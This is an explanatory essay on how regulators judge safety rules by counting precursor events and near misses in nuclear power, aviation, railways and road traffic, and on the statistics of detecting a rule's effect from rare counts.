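# Judging Safety Rules by Near Misses and Precursor Events When Disasters Are Too Rare to Count

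## What precursor events are and why regulators count them

Governments write many safety rules to prevent accidents that almost never happen, such as a reactor core melting, two passenger trains colliding at speed, or an airliner flying into a mountain. Such rules are hard to judge by their results. Suppose an industry suffers one disaster a century on average, and a new rule is meant to halve the risk. The chance of going thirty years without a disaster is about 74% if the rule does nothing and about 86% if it works as intended, so thirty years without one would be very weak evidence that the rule works.

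Regulators of nuclear plants, railways, aviation and chemical works count precursors because disasters are too rare to count. A precursor is an observed event or condition that would have led to a disaster if further failures had occurred with it, such as a train running past a red signal onto track that happens to be empty. Precursors are far more common than disasters, so regulators can detect a change in their number within years instead of generations. Legislators trying to prevent artificial intelligence disasters face the same difficulty as reactor regulators did, and they have a shorter record to work from.

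### Where the practice began

In nuclear power, the idea came out of a dispute about a calculation. In October 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, published the Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400. Its analysts estimated the chance of a core melt by tracing chains of equipment failures and human errors. The Commission then asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, pointed out that no commercial reactor had ever suffered a core melt, so experience could give only an upper bound on the probability. The bound was loose because the largest commercial reactors had by then run for only some 300 reactor-years. By a standard statistical rule, having no melts in that time rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about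 one per hundred reactor-years, which is about one melt a year in a fleet of 100 reactors.

The group could not tell whether the probabilities in WASH-1400 were too high or too low, but it was certain that the study understated its margins of error. In The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that nobody could measure whether the estimates were right. Some of his colleagues saw a partial check in the operating record. If the analysts had overlooked an important route to a core melt, its early stages should start to appear there. The group advised putting "potentially significant sequences and precursors, as they appear" through the same kind of analysis. The Commission set up a programme to do this in the summer of 1979 (Sattison, 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*).

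American aviation began paying attention to precursors after a crash. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an approach clearance on the way into Dulles Airport, near Washington, descended too early in poor visibility and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Investigators then learned that six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United crew had reported the incident and the company had alerted its own pilots, but according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), there was no mechanism for alerting pilots at other airlines.

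The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked NASA to build the Aviation Safety Reporting System because NASA neither punishes pilots nor investigates crashes. The system opened on 15 April 1976 and takes voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. It has received more than 2.3 million reports so far, according to its own *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), which calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". NASA now runs a similar system for US railroads.

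In October 1999, after the train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, Britain's Health and Safety Executive began publishing monthly reports on trains that pass red signals, according to *Signals passed at danger* by the Office of Rail and Road (ORR). ORR, the rail regulator, has since taken over the reports. A few years after the reports began, the rail industry's safety body, RSSB, built a statistical model of train accident precursors because collisions and derailments are rare, as it explains in *Tracking tends in train accident risk using an interactive dashboard*.

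### What the terms mean

Industries disagree on how broadly to define "precursor." The National Academy of Engineering committee chose a broad definition that covers the conditions, events and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents. Other bodies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, use the term only for events above some level of severity. If the threshold is high, staff may fail to report a dangerous event because nobody had foreseen its type, while a low threshold can produce too many false alarms for the people who read the reports to handle. The committee also warned that it may be impossible to define a reportable precursor precisely in new or immature technologies.

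*Near miss* is a narrower term than *precursor*. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) describes a near miss as an almost complete progression towards an accident, with one event missing. The United flight was a near miss in this sense. A cracked rail that an inspector finds is a precursor, since a train might have derailed on it, but hardly anyone would call it a near miss.

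A signal passed at danger, or SPAD, occurs when a train passes a stop signal without authority. Most SPADs are far from being near misses. British signals usually have 183 metres of clear track beyond them, called the overlap, and ORR explains that in most cases the train stops within it. A collision generally happens only if the train runs past the overlap and something is in its way. Both conditions held near Elstow in Bedfordshire on 19 June 2026. According to the investigators' interim findings, reported by White in *Interim report released on Elstow train collision in Bedfordshire*, a London-bound train passed a red signal at 58 mph, accelerated, and braked only ten seconds before it struck another passenger train, which had stopped unexpectedly on the line ahead. The driver died and more than 160 passengers were injured.

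A *leading indicator* is any measure meant to change before disasters happen. Precursor counts are one kind. ORR's *Annual report of health and safety on Britain's railways 2024 to 2025* treats deaths, injuries and modelled risk as useful but backward-looking. ORR's inspectors therefore also watch near misses, maintenance performance and the state of each company's safety management. A growing backlog of track repairs is a leading indicator even if no train has yet come to harm.

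*Exposure* is the amount of activity in which events could occur, measured in units such as train-kilometres, flights or reactor-years. Event counts have to be adjusted for exposure, as runway incursions show. A runway incursion occurs when an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without clearance. NBAA (2025), the trade association for American business aviation, reported FAA figures of 33.5 incursions per million take-offs and landings in 2023 and 29.5 in 2024, a fall of 12.1%. If traffic had grown by 14% that year, the number of incursions would have stayed about the same, even though each flight had become less likely to encounter one.

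Regulators can add up precursors in two ways. In a *raw count*, every event counts as one, so a light aircraft that edges over a painted line at an empty airfield counts as much as two airliners that miss each other by a few metres. A *risk-weighted indicator* weights each event by its estimated chance of becoming a disaster, or by the harm analysts would expect from it. The FAA has moved from raw counts towards risk weighting. Its earlier runway measures concentrated on the number and severity of incursions. According to the FAA's *Runway Safety*, its main measure since October 2019 has included accidents as well as incidents and weighted each by how close it came to killing someone.

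RSSB's Precursor Indicator Model does similar work for British trains. RSSB's *Safety Risk Analysis* describes how the model tracks more than 50 potential causes of collision or derailment, from near misses to equipment faults. Collier explains in *Regional risk monitoring with the Precursor Indicator Model* that it also adjusts for growing traffic and puts different harms on one scale, with one death equal to ten major injuries.

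### Rate times probability

All of these measures rest on one piece of arithmetic:

**disaster rate = precursor rate × conditional disaster probability**

The conditional disaster probability is the chance that a given precursor would have become a disaster. An industry with 100 precursors a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a disaster, would average 0.01 disasters a year, or one a century, as in the case at the start. Suppose Rule A prevents half the precursors and leaves the rest as dangerous as before. Rule B prevents none of them but halves the chance that each one becomes a disaster.

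| | Precursors per year | Chance that each becomes a disaster | Disasters per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any rule | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 years |
| With Rule A | 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.005 | 200 years |
| With Rule B | 100 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.005 | 200 years |

The two rules are equally valuable, but an official who watched only the raw count would credit Rule A with a 50% improvement and conclude that Rule B had failed. Rules like Rule B are common. One example is British train protection equipment, which brakes a train that has already passed a red signal.

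A risk-weighted indicator can detect both effects only if analysts re-estimate the weights after the rule takes effect. If they keep multiplying by the old 1 in 10,000, the indicator under Rule B stays at 0.01 and is no better than the raw count.

Real precursors also differ in how dangerous they are, so in practice the multiplication runs separately for each type and the products are then summed:

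**disaster rate = n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + n₃p₃ + …**

Each *n* is the yearly number of one type of precursor, and each *p* is its conditional disaster probability. A risk-weighted indicator is meant to estimate this sum.

Analysts estimate *p* by combining the probabilities of the steps that lead from a precursor to a disaster. To use invented figures, if one SPAD in a hundred runs past the overlap, and another train is in the way in one in a hundred of those cases, the chance of a collision is 1 in 10,000. Each step is common enough that analysts can observe it, or at least estimate its probability with some confidence. They can't get *p* by counting how many precursors end in disaster, because in the example above that would mean waiting a century for a single case, which is the problem precursors were supposed to solve.

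This is the method of probabilistic risk analysis, the technique behind WASH-1400, and it can go wrong when the two probabilities are combined. The second probability has to be the chance of finding a train in the way *given* that a signal has been passed at red, and signals are often red because there is a train ahead. At Elstow the stopped train was affecting the signal. An analyst who used the chance of finding a train on any random stretch of track would get a figure that was far too low. The National Academy of Engineering committee thought precursor records could help correct some of these mistakes. If the records show two failures occurring together more often than the model predicts, the model is wrong to treat them as independent. But the committee also accepted that analysts may be mistaken about which further events an accident would have needed. The conditional probability is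 always a calculation, and the doubts Lewis's group had about WASH-1400 apply to it as well.

### Three questions for any study

The same committee wrote that trends in precursors can help to show whether a safety measure has worked. To draw that conclusion, a researcher needs good evidence that precursors really became less common, that the measure caused the decline, and that the risk of disaster fell too. All three are hard to show for runway incursions.

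The 12.1% drop between 2023 and 2024 is in *documented* incursions per million operations. The rate adjusts for traffic, but the drop could still reflect a change in how many incursions people report or how officials classify them. Reporting can change a lot without any change in safety. For example, NASA's scheme urges aviation staff, "When in Doubt, Fill it Out!", and if more of them follow that advice, its totals will rise.

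The cause of a fall in incursions is harder to establish. The FAA runs a programme that changes the markings, signs or layout of airport locations with a history of incursions. By March 2023 it had dealt with 91 locations, and the FAA reports an average reduction in incursions of 78%. Some of that reduction would probably have happened anyway. Incursions at any one location are few and partly a matter of luck, so a location chosen after a bad run will tend to have fewer afterwards, even if nothing is changed. Luck is unlikely to explain all of a 78% fall, but without similar locations that the FAA left alone, nobody can say how much of it the programme caused.

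Even a real fall in precursor events, with a known cause, may not reduce the danger. In 2025 American airports recorded more than 1,600 runway incursions, about 1% fewer than the year before. Over the same period, severe incursions, in which aircraft narrowly avoided a collision or came close enough to risk one, rose by 44%, according to AVweb's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025*. But that increase is based on small numbers, since there were only nine severe incursions in fiscal 2024 and four more would be enough to produce it. On British railways, by contrast, ORR reported that SPADs kept rising in 2024–25 while the overall risk of a train accident stayed broadly in line with recent years.

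## Theory: when fewer precursors mean less risk of disaster

Fewer precursors do not always mean less risk. To see when they do, we can add a term *u* to the sum above for the rate of disasters that happen without any of the counted precursors.

**disaster rate = n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + … + u**

An official who sees the *n*s fall can safely conclude that the whole sum has fallen if four conditions hold. The events that the rule prevents must share their causes with disasters. The conditional disaster probability of the remaining events must not rise enough to cancel the gain. The counted events must cover the main routes to disaster, so that *u* is small. And the rule must not create a new route to disaster.

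In the industry with 100 precursors a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a disaster, precursors lead to an expected 0.01 disasters a year. Suppose that disasters with no counted precursor add another 0.005. A rule that halves the precursors then cuts the total by a third, from 0.015 to 0.010. If the same rule also creates a new hazard that adds 0.006 disasters a year, the total rises to 0.016, even though the precursor count still falls by 50%.

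A rule can also reduce the count by preventing only events that would not have led to disaster. Most trains that pass a red signal stop within the overlap. A rule that prevented only these short overruns would greatly reduce SPADs but leave collisions as likely as before, because the remaining SPADs would be more dangerous on average.

The record of American reactors suggests that the conditional probability can change a lot while the precursor rate stays about the same. Analysts found 169 precursors for 1969–79 and 58 for 1980–81, which Sattison describes as about the same number per year. That can only be right per reactor, since many more reactors were running by 1980. Yet the analysts' estimate of core damage frequency fell from 2.3 to 0.16 per thousand reactor-years, a factor of 14. Sattison credits more reliable systems, extra protection and weaker links between failures. Some of the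 drop, however, is due to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which damaged a core and so counts in the earlier period with a conditional probability of 1.

The overall precursor rate can also hide a rise in serious precursors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Results, Trends, and Insights of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* (2013) found no significant trend in the rate of all precursors between 2003 and 2012. But only one precursor in 2003–2009 had a conditional core damage probability of 1 in 10,000 or more, while seven did in 2010–2012. The previous decade had 20 such events, so the increase may have been a return to older levels after a quiet spell.

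### Heinrich's triangle

The belief that small accidents predict large ones comes largely from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Safety managers drew this as a triangle with the major injury at the top, and many concluded that preventing the accidents at the base would also reduce major injuries.

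The ratio supports the conclusion only if near misses and serious accidents have the same causes in similar proportions, which researchers call the common-cause hypothesis. There could be 300 harmless events for every major injury even if the two were unrelated, just as a town may have 300 bicycle thefts for every house fire.

Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf tested the hypothesis on British railway data in a 2004 paper. They sorted causes into 21 types and compared how often each type appeared in events that led to injury or death, events that led only to damage, and near misses. Only three types differed significantly in frequency. This is some support for the hypothesis, but a small sample can fail to reveal a real difference. They also grouped injuries with deaths, so the test could not show whether a passenger's bruise and a train crash have similar causes.

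Fred Manuele, an American safety engineer who is among the triangle's best-known critics, looked for the records behind Heinrich's figures and could not find them. He also pointed to US workers' compensation claims between 1999 and 2003, when the frequency of claims under $2,000 fell by 34% but that of claims over $50,000 fell by only 7%. A 1998 study by Saloniemi and Oksanen likewise found that fatal and non-fatal accidents in Finland did not rise and fall together. Under-reporting could explain part of these differences, since minor injuries are easier to hide than deaths.

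An article in the trade magazine ISHN argues that serious injuries and deaths have causes "different in kind" from those of lesser injuries, but still have identifiable precursors of their own. This view fits the evidence better than either accepting the triangle or rejecting it entirely. Fewer slips on a staircase probably mean fewer broken necks there, but they are weak evidence that an explosion is less likely. BP's Texas City refinery had a good injury rate before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005.

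### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have faced the same problem and worked out its logic more strictly. A trial that waits for patients to die can take many years, so researchers often measure a *surrogate endpoint* instead, such as blood pressure or tumour size. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate is valid if a test of whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the outcome that matters. In plain words, his criteria are:

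- The treatment changes the surrogate.
- The treatment changes the true outcome.
- The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
- Once you know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient had tells you nothing more about the outcome.

The last criterion is the hardest to meet. For a safety rule, it means that two industries with the same precursor record must face the same risk of disaster, even if only one of them is under the rule. Equipment that brakes a train after it has passed a red signal does not meet this criterion, because it makes each SPAD less dangerous without preventing any. The SPAD count therefore understates the equipment's benefit, which is an error on the cautious side. Disasters are too rare to provide the data researchers need to check the second and fourth criteria directly, so a regulator usually has to argue from engineering that the criteria hold.

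The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed that a plausible argument can fail badly. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats, expecting to save lives. The researchers first checked that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, then assigned the patients for whom it worked to continue the drug or switch to a placebo.

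Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Disturbed heart rhythm or cardiac arrest caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo. The extra beats did predict death and the drugs suppressed them, so doctors who watched only the extra beats would have thought the drugs were working. But the drugs could apparently also set off fatal rhythms themselves.

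Safety measures can do this too. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the procedures for certain fires required a "self-induced" station blackout, in which staff deliberately cut the plant's own power. In 2010 a valve failure disabled part of the cooling system. The NRC staff concluded that the plant could not have recovered if such a fire had broken out while that part was disabled, and that the blackout procedures had made the event 10 to 100 times riskier.

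### From near-collisions to crashes

Road-safety researchers have tried to estimate, from observation alone, how likely a near miss is to become a disaster. They start by choosing a measure of closeness, such as post-encroachment time. This is the number of seconds between one car leaving a spot and a second car, on a crossing path, reaching it, so a value of zero means the cars touch.

They then film a junction, note the closest pass in each hour, and reverse the sign so that the most dangerous values are the largest. To these hourly extremes they fit a generalised extreme value distribution, a family of curves that describes the largest values in many kinds of data. Last, they extend the fitted curve to zero, where they may have no observations at all, and read off the chance of a crash:

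**chance of a crash in an hour = 1 − exp(−[1 − ξμ/σ]^(−1/ξ))**

Here *μ* is the location of the curve, *σ* is its spread, and *ξ*, which is not zero in this version of the formula, sets how slowly its tail declines. As *ξ* approaches zero, the chance approaches 1 − exp(−e^(μ/σ)). Suppose *μ* is −3 seconds, so the closest pass in an hour is typically about three seconds, and *σ* is 0.30 seconds. If every hour of the year is alike, this limiting formula predicts about 0.4 crashes a year. With a spread of 0.35 seconds, it predicts about 1.7. The 0.05-second increase in spread, which would be hard to detect in a few days of film, roughly quadruples the predicted number of crashes.

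Songchitruksa and Tarko compared such forecasts with real crashes in a 2006 study of right-angle collisions at junctions with traffic lights. The forecast fell within the range that the crash records allowed at seven of 12 sites. They attributed much of the uncertainty to short observation periods, and calculated that three to six weeks of filming might give estimates as precise as four years of crash records. Still, seven matches out of 12 are too few to justify relying on the forecast at any one junction yet.

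The method also relies on the common-cause hypothesis, because it assumes that crashes lie at the far end of the same curve as near-collisions. Most near-collisions stay harmless because someone brakes, but a driver who has fallen asleep does not brake. If sleeping drivers cause many of the crashes, a curve fitted to alert drivers' near-collisions will not account for those crashes. Reactors pose a more basic problem, because no single quantity measures how close a plant has come to a core melt across all the ways one can happen.

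### Disasters that nobody listed

The most serious objection to precursor measures concerns *u*. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in complex, tightly linked systems, small failures combine in ways that designers cannot foresee. If he is right, the worst disasters will come from combinations that are not on any list of precursors, and a regulator could reduce all the listed precursors without making those disasters less likely.

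A much-quoted kind of statistic seems to support him. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, state that the regulator's risk models failed to capture 30% of US precursors between 2000 and 2010, citing the NRC's *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* (2010). Two earlier reports in the same series give the share of precursors whose starting event or type of failure did not appear explicitly in the risk assessment *for the plant where it happened*. That share was about 20% for fiscal years 1994–2002 (Reyes 2004, *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*) and about 36% for 1996–2005 (Reyes 2006, *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program*). The plants' risk assessments are distinct from the regulator's own standardised models. If the 2010 report used the same definition, the 30% measures gaps in individual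 plants' assessments and is weaker evidence of what the regulator's models could handle.

The list behind the 36% also contains a lot of repetition. Of its 47 entries, which count each affected reactor separately, 12 involve cracks in the same kind of nozzle on top of the reactor vessel. But other entries are just the kind of event Perrow had in mind. At Wolf Creek in Kansas in 1996, ice formed on the cooling-water intake screens, and the plant lost half of its emergency service water while a steam-driven backup pump was unavailable.

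Defenders of precursor analysis can reply that this list exists only because the method found the missing combinations. Analysts start from what happened, so an event can enter the record even if no model contained it. Sattison argues that if analysts cannot fit a noteworthy event into a risk model, the model may be inadequate. NASA's *An Accident Precursor Analysis Process Tailored for NASA Space Systems* treats mismatches between models and observed anomalies as the leading sign of an underappreciated risk.

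The NRC staff describe two good examples. In 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to both reactors at North Anna in Virginia while one backup pump was out of service for testing, and then an emergency generator failed for an unrelated reason. In 2012 a fault in one phase of the power supply at Byron in Illinois left safety equipment without usable electricity for eight minutes, until operators worked out what was wrong. The NRC issued a bulletin about the design weakness. The staff reviewed the 2012 events against the industry's modelling standard and found no inadequacy in the standard, though a particular plant's model can still omit something even when the standard is sound.

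This is a good reply, but it works only for combinations that partly appear before the disaster and that analysts can make sense of. For a long time they often could not. In 1990 they scored 28 precursors and set aside 53 other potentially significant events as impractical to analyse or too poorly documented. Reyes reported in 2004 that about a quarter of the events in the database for 1969–1994 were in the "impractical" category, but only two since 1995. Hindsight also makes precursors look more obvious than they were. *Understanding Accident Precursors* gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*: every earlier launch in which hot gas had leaked past the rubber seals was a precursor, because on a cold enough day the seals would have failed.

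Fukushima gives some idea of what a precursor record can miss. Wheatley and colleagues used precursors to estimate core damage frequency across 2,800 reactor-years in Japan, South Korea and India, with rough scores based on an international severity scale. Without the Fukushima events of 2011, the estimate is 1.4 per 10,000 reactor-years, similar to western Europe's. Including them adds 12.1. At the lower rate, the chance of at least one core melt in the region over that whole period would have been about one in three, so a single melt would be little evidence against the method. The chance of at least three would have been below 1% if reactors failed independently, but at Fukushima one tsunami disabled the cooling of all three reactors that melted.

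## Statistics: how many events are needed to detect a rule's effect

The calculation about Fukushima used the Poisson model, the usual starting point for counting rare events. The model assumes that events happen independently of one another and at a steady average rate. If the rate is *λ* per unit of exposure, the chance of exactly *k* events in *T* units is

**P(k events) = e^(−λT) × (λT)^k / k!**

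In this model the variance of a count equals its mean, so the standard deviation is the square root of the mean. If an industry averages 100 precursors a year, its annual count will typically vary by about 10 in either direction even when safety hasn't changed. If it averages four, the count will typically vary by about two, which is half the average.

### What an accident-free record can prove

When *k* is zero, the formula becomes e^(−λT). This equals 5% when *λT* is 2.996, so after *T* units of exposure with no events, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*T*. This is called the *rule of three*, and it was used to calculate the earlier bound of one core melt per hundred reactor-years. Doctors also use it, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise call a technique safe because none of their patients has been harmed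 yet.

Showing that core damage frequency is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year takes 30,000 accident-free reactor-years. The American fleet has 95 reactors, including one that has yet to restart, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. A fleet of that size would need over 300 years. If it had one accident in that time, the requirement would rise to about 47,000 reactor-years. A stricter target would take even longer to verify, and 1 in 10,000 is not ambitious. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) reports a median of about 1 in 20,000 across then-recent risk-model estimates for 61 American reactors.

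The rule gives an upper bound, and treating it as a best estimate overstates the risk. If an analyst multiplies the 95% bounds for two steps on the way to a disaster, and the evidence on the steps is independent, both bounds will be too low at once only about one time in 400. The product is therefore far more pessimistic than "95%" suggests. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes this criticism, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such caution can backfire in later decisions. They advise analysts to be "candid" rather than "conservative".

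### Comparing the years before a rule with the years after

Suppose a regulator counts precursors for equal periods before and after a rule, with the same exposure in each. The expected count is *μ* before the rule and *rμ* after it, where *r* is the rate ratio. The difference between the two counts averages μ(1 − r), and its standard deviation is √(μ(1 + r)) because the variances of independent counts add.

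A test at 5% significance gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. To pass it, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard deviations. For 80% power, the expected difference has to sit another 0.84 standard deviations beyond that threshold, or 2.80 in all:

**μ(1 − r) = 2.80 × √(μ(1 + r))**

Squaring both sides and solving for *μ* gives the number of events the regulator should expect before the rule:

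**μ = 7.84 × (1 + r) / (1 − r)²**

The last column of the table converts this into years for American reactors, which had 74 precursors in 2015–2024, or 7.4 a year (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*).

| True effect of the rule | Rate ratio | Expected events before the rule | Years of counting on each side, at 7.4 a year before the rule |
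|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the rate | 0.5 | 47 | 6 |
| Cuts it by 25% | 0.75 | 220 | 30 |
| Cuts it by 10% | 0.9 | 1,490 | 201 |

The number of events needed grows quickly as the effect gets smaller, because the formula divides by the square of the effect's size. The formula assumes that counts follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation for only a handful of events.

Counting core damage accidents instead of precursors would be impractical. The United States had one such accident, at Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. At that rate a regulator would need some 180,000 reactor-years to accumulate 47 accidents, and then as many again under the new rule. Runway incursions are far more common, at about 1,600 a year. Under the Poisson model, the 12% drop in their rate in 2024 is too large to attribute to chance, but chance could easily produce the 1% drop in 2025. Severe incursions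 rose 44% from a starting count of nine, but detecting a rise of that size reliably takes a starting count of about 100.

A regulator with old records can lengthen the "before" period, but this helps only up to a point. Even if the old rate were known exactly, detecting a halving would take an expected 26 events at the old rate, instead of 47. Older records also tend to cover plants and reporting rules that are less like today's.

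### Events that come in clusters

Real counts usually vary more than the Poisson model predicts (*overdispersion*), partly because a single cause can produce several events. In April 2024 a backup diesel generator failed at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, and the NRC recorded a precursor for each of the plant's two reactors. If every fault affected two reactors like this, the variance of the count would be twice its mean. Every figure in the table's third column would then double, and detecting a halving would take 94 events.

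Overdispersion also arises when the underlying rate varies from year to year, for instance with the weather. The analyst has to estimate the amount of overdispersion from the same data, as Hauer points out for road accidents, and ten yearly totals allow only a rough estimate. An analyst who ignores overdispersion will find too many changes statistically significant.

### "No significant trend" among American reactors

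NRC analysts identified the 74 precursors from plants' event reports and inspection findings, an average of 37 per five-year period. Suppose a rule had taken effect halfway through the decade, and the expected count for the first five years was 37. By the formula above, a comparison of the two periods would have had about 70% power to detect a halving and about 20% to detect a 25% fall. Most regulators would be pleased with a rule that prevented a quarter of all precursors, but this test would fail to detect that effect about four times out of five.

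Even if the counts before and after the rule were both 37, the 95% confidence interval for the rate ratio would run from about 0.63 to 1.58, so the true rate could have fallen by a third or risen by half.

The NRC tested for a steady trend over the ten years and found none for precursors as a whole. The p-value was 0.6, meaning that a constant rate would produce a trend at least this strong 60% of the time. Hunter concludes from the lack of rising trends that the industry's risk profile is flat or decreasing and that "current agency oversight programs and licensing activities remain effective." The data can't support a conclusion that strong, because with 74 events, such a test would miss a steady doubling of the rate between the first year and the last about half the time. The rate would have to nearly triple for the test to reach 80% power.

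Precursors involving emergency diesel generators show the problem on a smaller scale. There were 16 in the latest three years, tying the record for any three-year period in the programme's history. The ten-year trend has a p-value of 0.2, so the report classes it as "no trend", though it notes the increase separately. The only significant result among the nine groups tested, a fall at boiling-water reactors, is also weak evidence. Nine independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 37% of the time, though this is only a rough guide because the groups overlap.

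The NRC has a better argument in the long record, since 74 is the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. That is evidence of a decline over several decades, but not of the effect of any rule adopted in the last decade.

### Why weighting costs precision

A risk-weighted indicator is closer to what a regulator wants to know than a raw count is, but it is also noisier, because a few dangerous events can dominate the sum. The *effective sample size* measures the loss. It is the number of equally weighted events that would give the same relative precision:

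**effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)**

Ten events of equal weight have an effective size of ten. If one event has a weight of 91 and the other nine have a weight of 1 each, the effective size is 10,000 / 8,290, or about 1.2. The indicator then depends almost entirely on whether that one event happened.

Risk is nearly as concentrated among American reactor precursors. Two of the 74, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. The effective sample size is therefore at most 4.7, which it reaches if those two are equally dangerous and the other 72 share the remaining risk evenly. Because the relative standard error is one over the square root of the sample size, it is about 12% for the raw count but at least 46% for the weighted sum. At 4.7 effective events per decade, a regulator would need a century of data both before and after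 a rule to detect a halving of risk with 80% power. The NRC found no significant trend in its weighted index either (p = 0.7), but with so few effective events it was very unlikely to detect one.

A possible compromise is to count only precursors above some level of danger, each as one event. Sattison gives yearly numbers by danger band. Those with a conditional core damage probability of at least 1 in 10,000 total 63 for 1984–1990 and 31 for 1991–1997. The difference of 32 is 3.3 standard deviations, so chance is a poor explanation under the Poisson model. But the NRC changed its selection criteria and risk models several times in those years, so Sattison considers it inappropriate to infer overall risk trends from the reports. A significance test addresses only chance, so it can't show whether the fleet became safer or the scoring changed.

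### Why the period before a rule looks unusually bad

Governments often write safety rules after something has gone wrong, and this biases before-and-after comparisons even when the counts are large. Suppose an industry averages ten serious near misses a year, and the government acts after the first year with 15 or more. By chance, about one year in twelve will be that bad, and those years average 16.2 near misses. If the rule does nothing, the expected count for the next year is still ten. The government will see a fall of 38% and credit the rule. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

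The size of the bias depends on what prompted the rule. A rule adopted because the count was high is subject to the full bias. If a single disaster prompted the rule, and precursors occur independently at a steady rate, the number of *other* precursors that year should be no higher than usual, so there should be no bias. There is still bias if the industry was going through a bad spell that would have passed anyway, or if the measure includes the disaster itself. Including the disaster especially distorts risk-weighted indicators, as Three Mile Island did to the estimate for 1969–79.

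Road engineers know the problem well, because they tend to rebuild the stretches of road with the worst records. Their standard remedy is the *empirical Bayes* method, which Hauer, Harwood and colleagues, in *Estimating safety by the empirical Bayes method*, set out as a tutorial. By their account the correction matters whenever a site's accident history is connected with the reason for studying it. The engineer first predicts how many crashes a road of that type and traffic would normally have, then averages the prediction with the road's own count:

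**estimate = w × predicted + (1 − w) × observed, where w = 1 / (1 + predicted/φ)**

The parameter *φ* comes from data on similar roads. It is large when underlying risk varies little among those roads, and the prediction then gets more weight.

*Beyond Empirical Bayes* (2026) gives the example of a one-mile rural road with a predicted four crashes a year, 12 observed, and a *φ* of 5. The prediction gets a weight of 0.56, so the estimate is about 7.5. Suppose the county then puts up new signs and the road has seven or eight crashes the next year. Comparing that count with the 12 observed would suggest a fall of nearly 40%, but comparing it with the estimate shows almost no effect.

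The correction is often smaller. MoDOT's *Data-Driven Safety Training* includes an example from a stretch of US Route 50 in Missouri, where the state's engineers predicted 7.27 crashes in three years and observed nine. The method gave an estimate of 7.81.

The method needs what *Empirical Bayes approach to the estimation of "unsafety"* calls a reference population, a set of similar entities whose average and spread the analyst knows. Roads can supply one because a state has thousands of comparable miles, but a country has only one nuclear industry, and a national rule applies to all of it at once. The analyst can use a longer history or other countries instead, but has to argue that they are comparable.

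### Combining precursors with prior knowledge

Where no reference population exists, Bayesian analysts use other knowledge, such as engineering models or expert judgement. They express it as a *prior*, a probability distribution for the rate before the new data arrive. For Poisson counts the convenient choice is a gamma distribution with two parameters, *α* and *β*. It works as if the analyst had already seen *α* events in *β* units of exposure. After *R* real events in *T* units, the average of the updated distribution is

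**estimated rate = (α + R) / (β + T)**

This avoids a problem with the plain method, which divides events by exposure and so estimates a rate of zero when no events have happened yet. Quigley, Bedford and Walls call such estimates overly optimistic in their railway study, *Estimating Rate of Occurrence of Rare Events with Empirical Bayes*.

When data are sparse, however, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. Siu and colleagues show this with large early releases of radioactive material, of which American reactors had none in 3,839 reactor-years. They tried priors that statisticians call "non-informative" because they are supposed to add as little information as possible. One, with *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0, gives an estimate of 1.3 releases per 10,000 reactor-years. Another, with *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 50,000, has a mean of 1 per 100,000, taken from past risk models, and gives an estimate of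 0.09 per 10,000. The two estimates differ by a factor of 14, even though they use the same record. Under the second prior, the 3,839 reactor-years without a release lowered the estimate by only 7%. Siu and colleagues present these results as illustrations and recommend a prior that reflects what analysts know.

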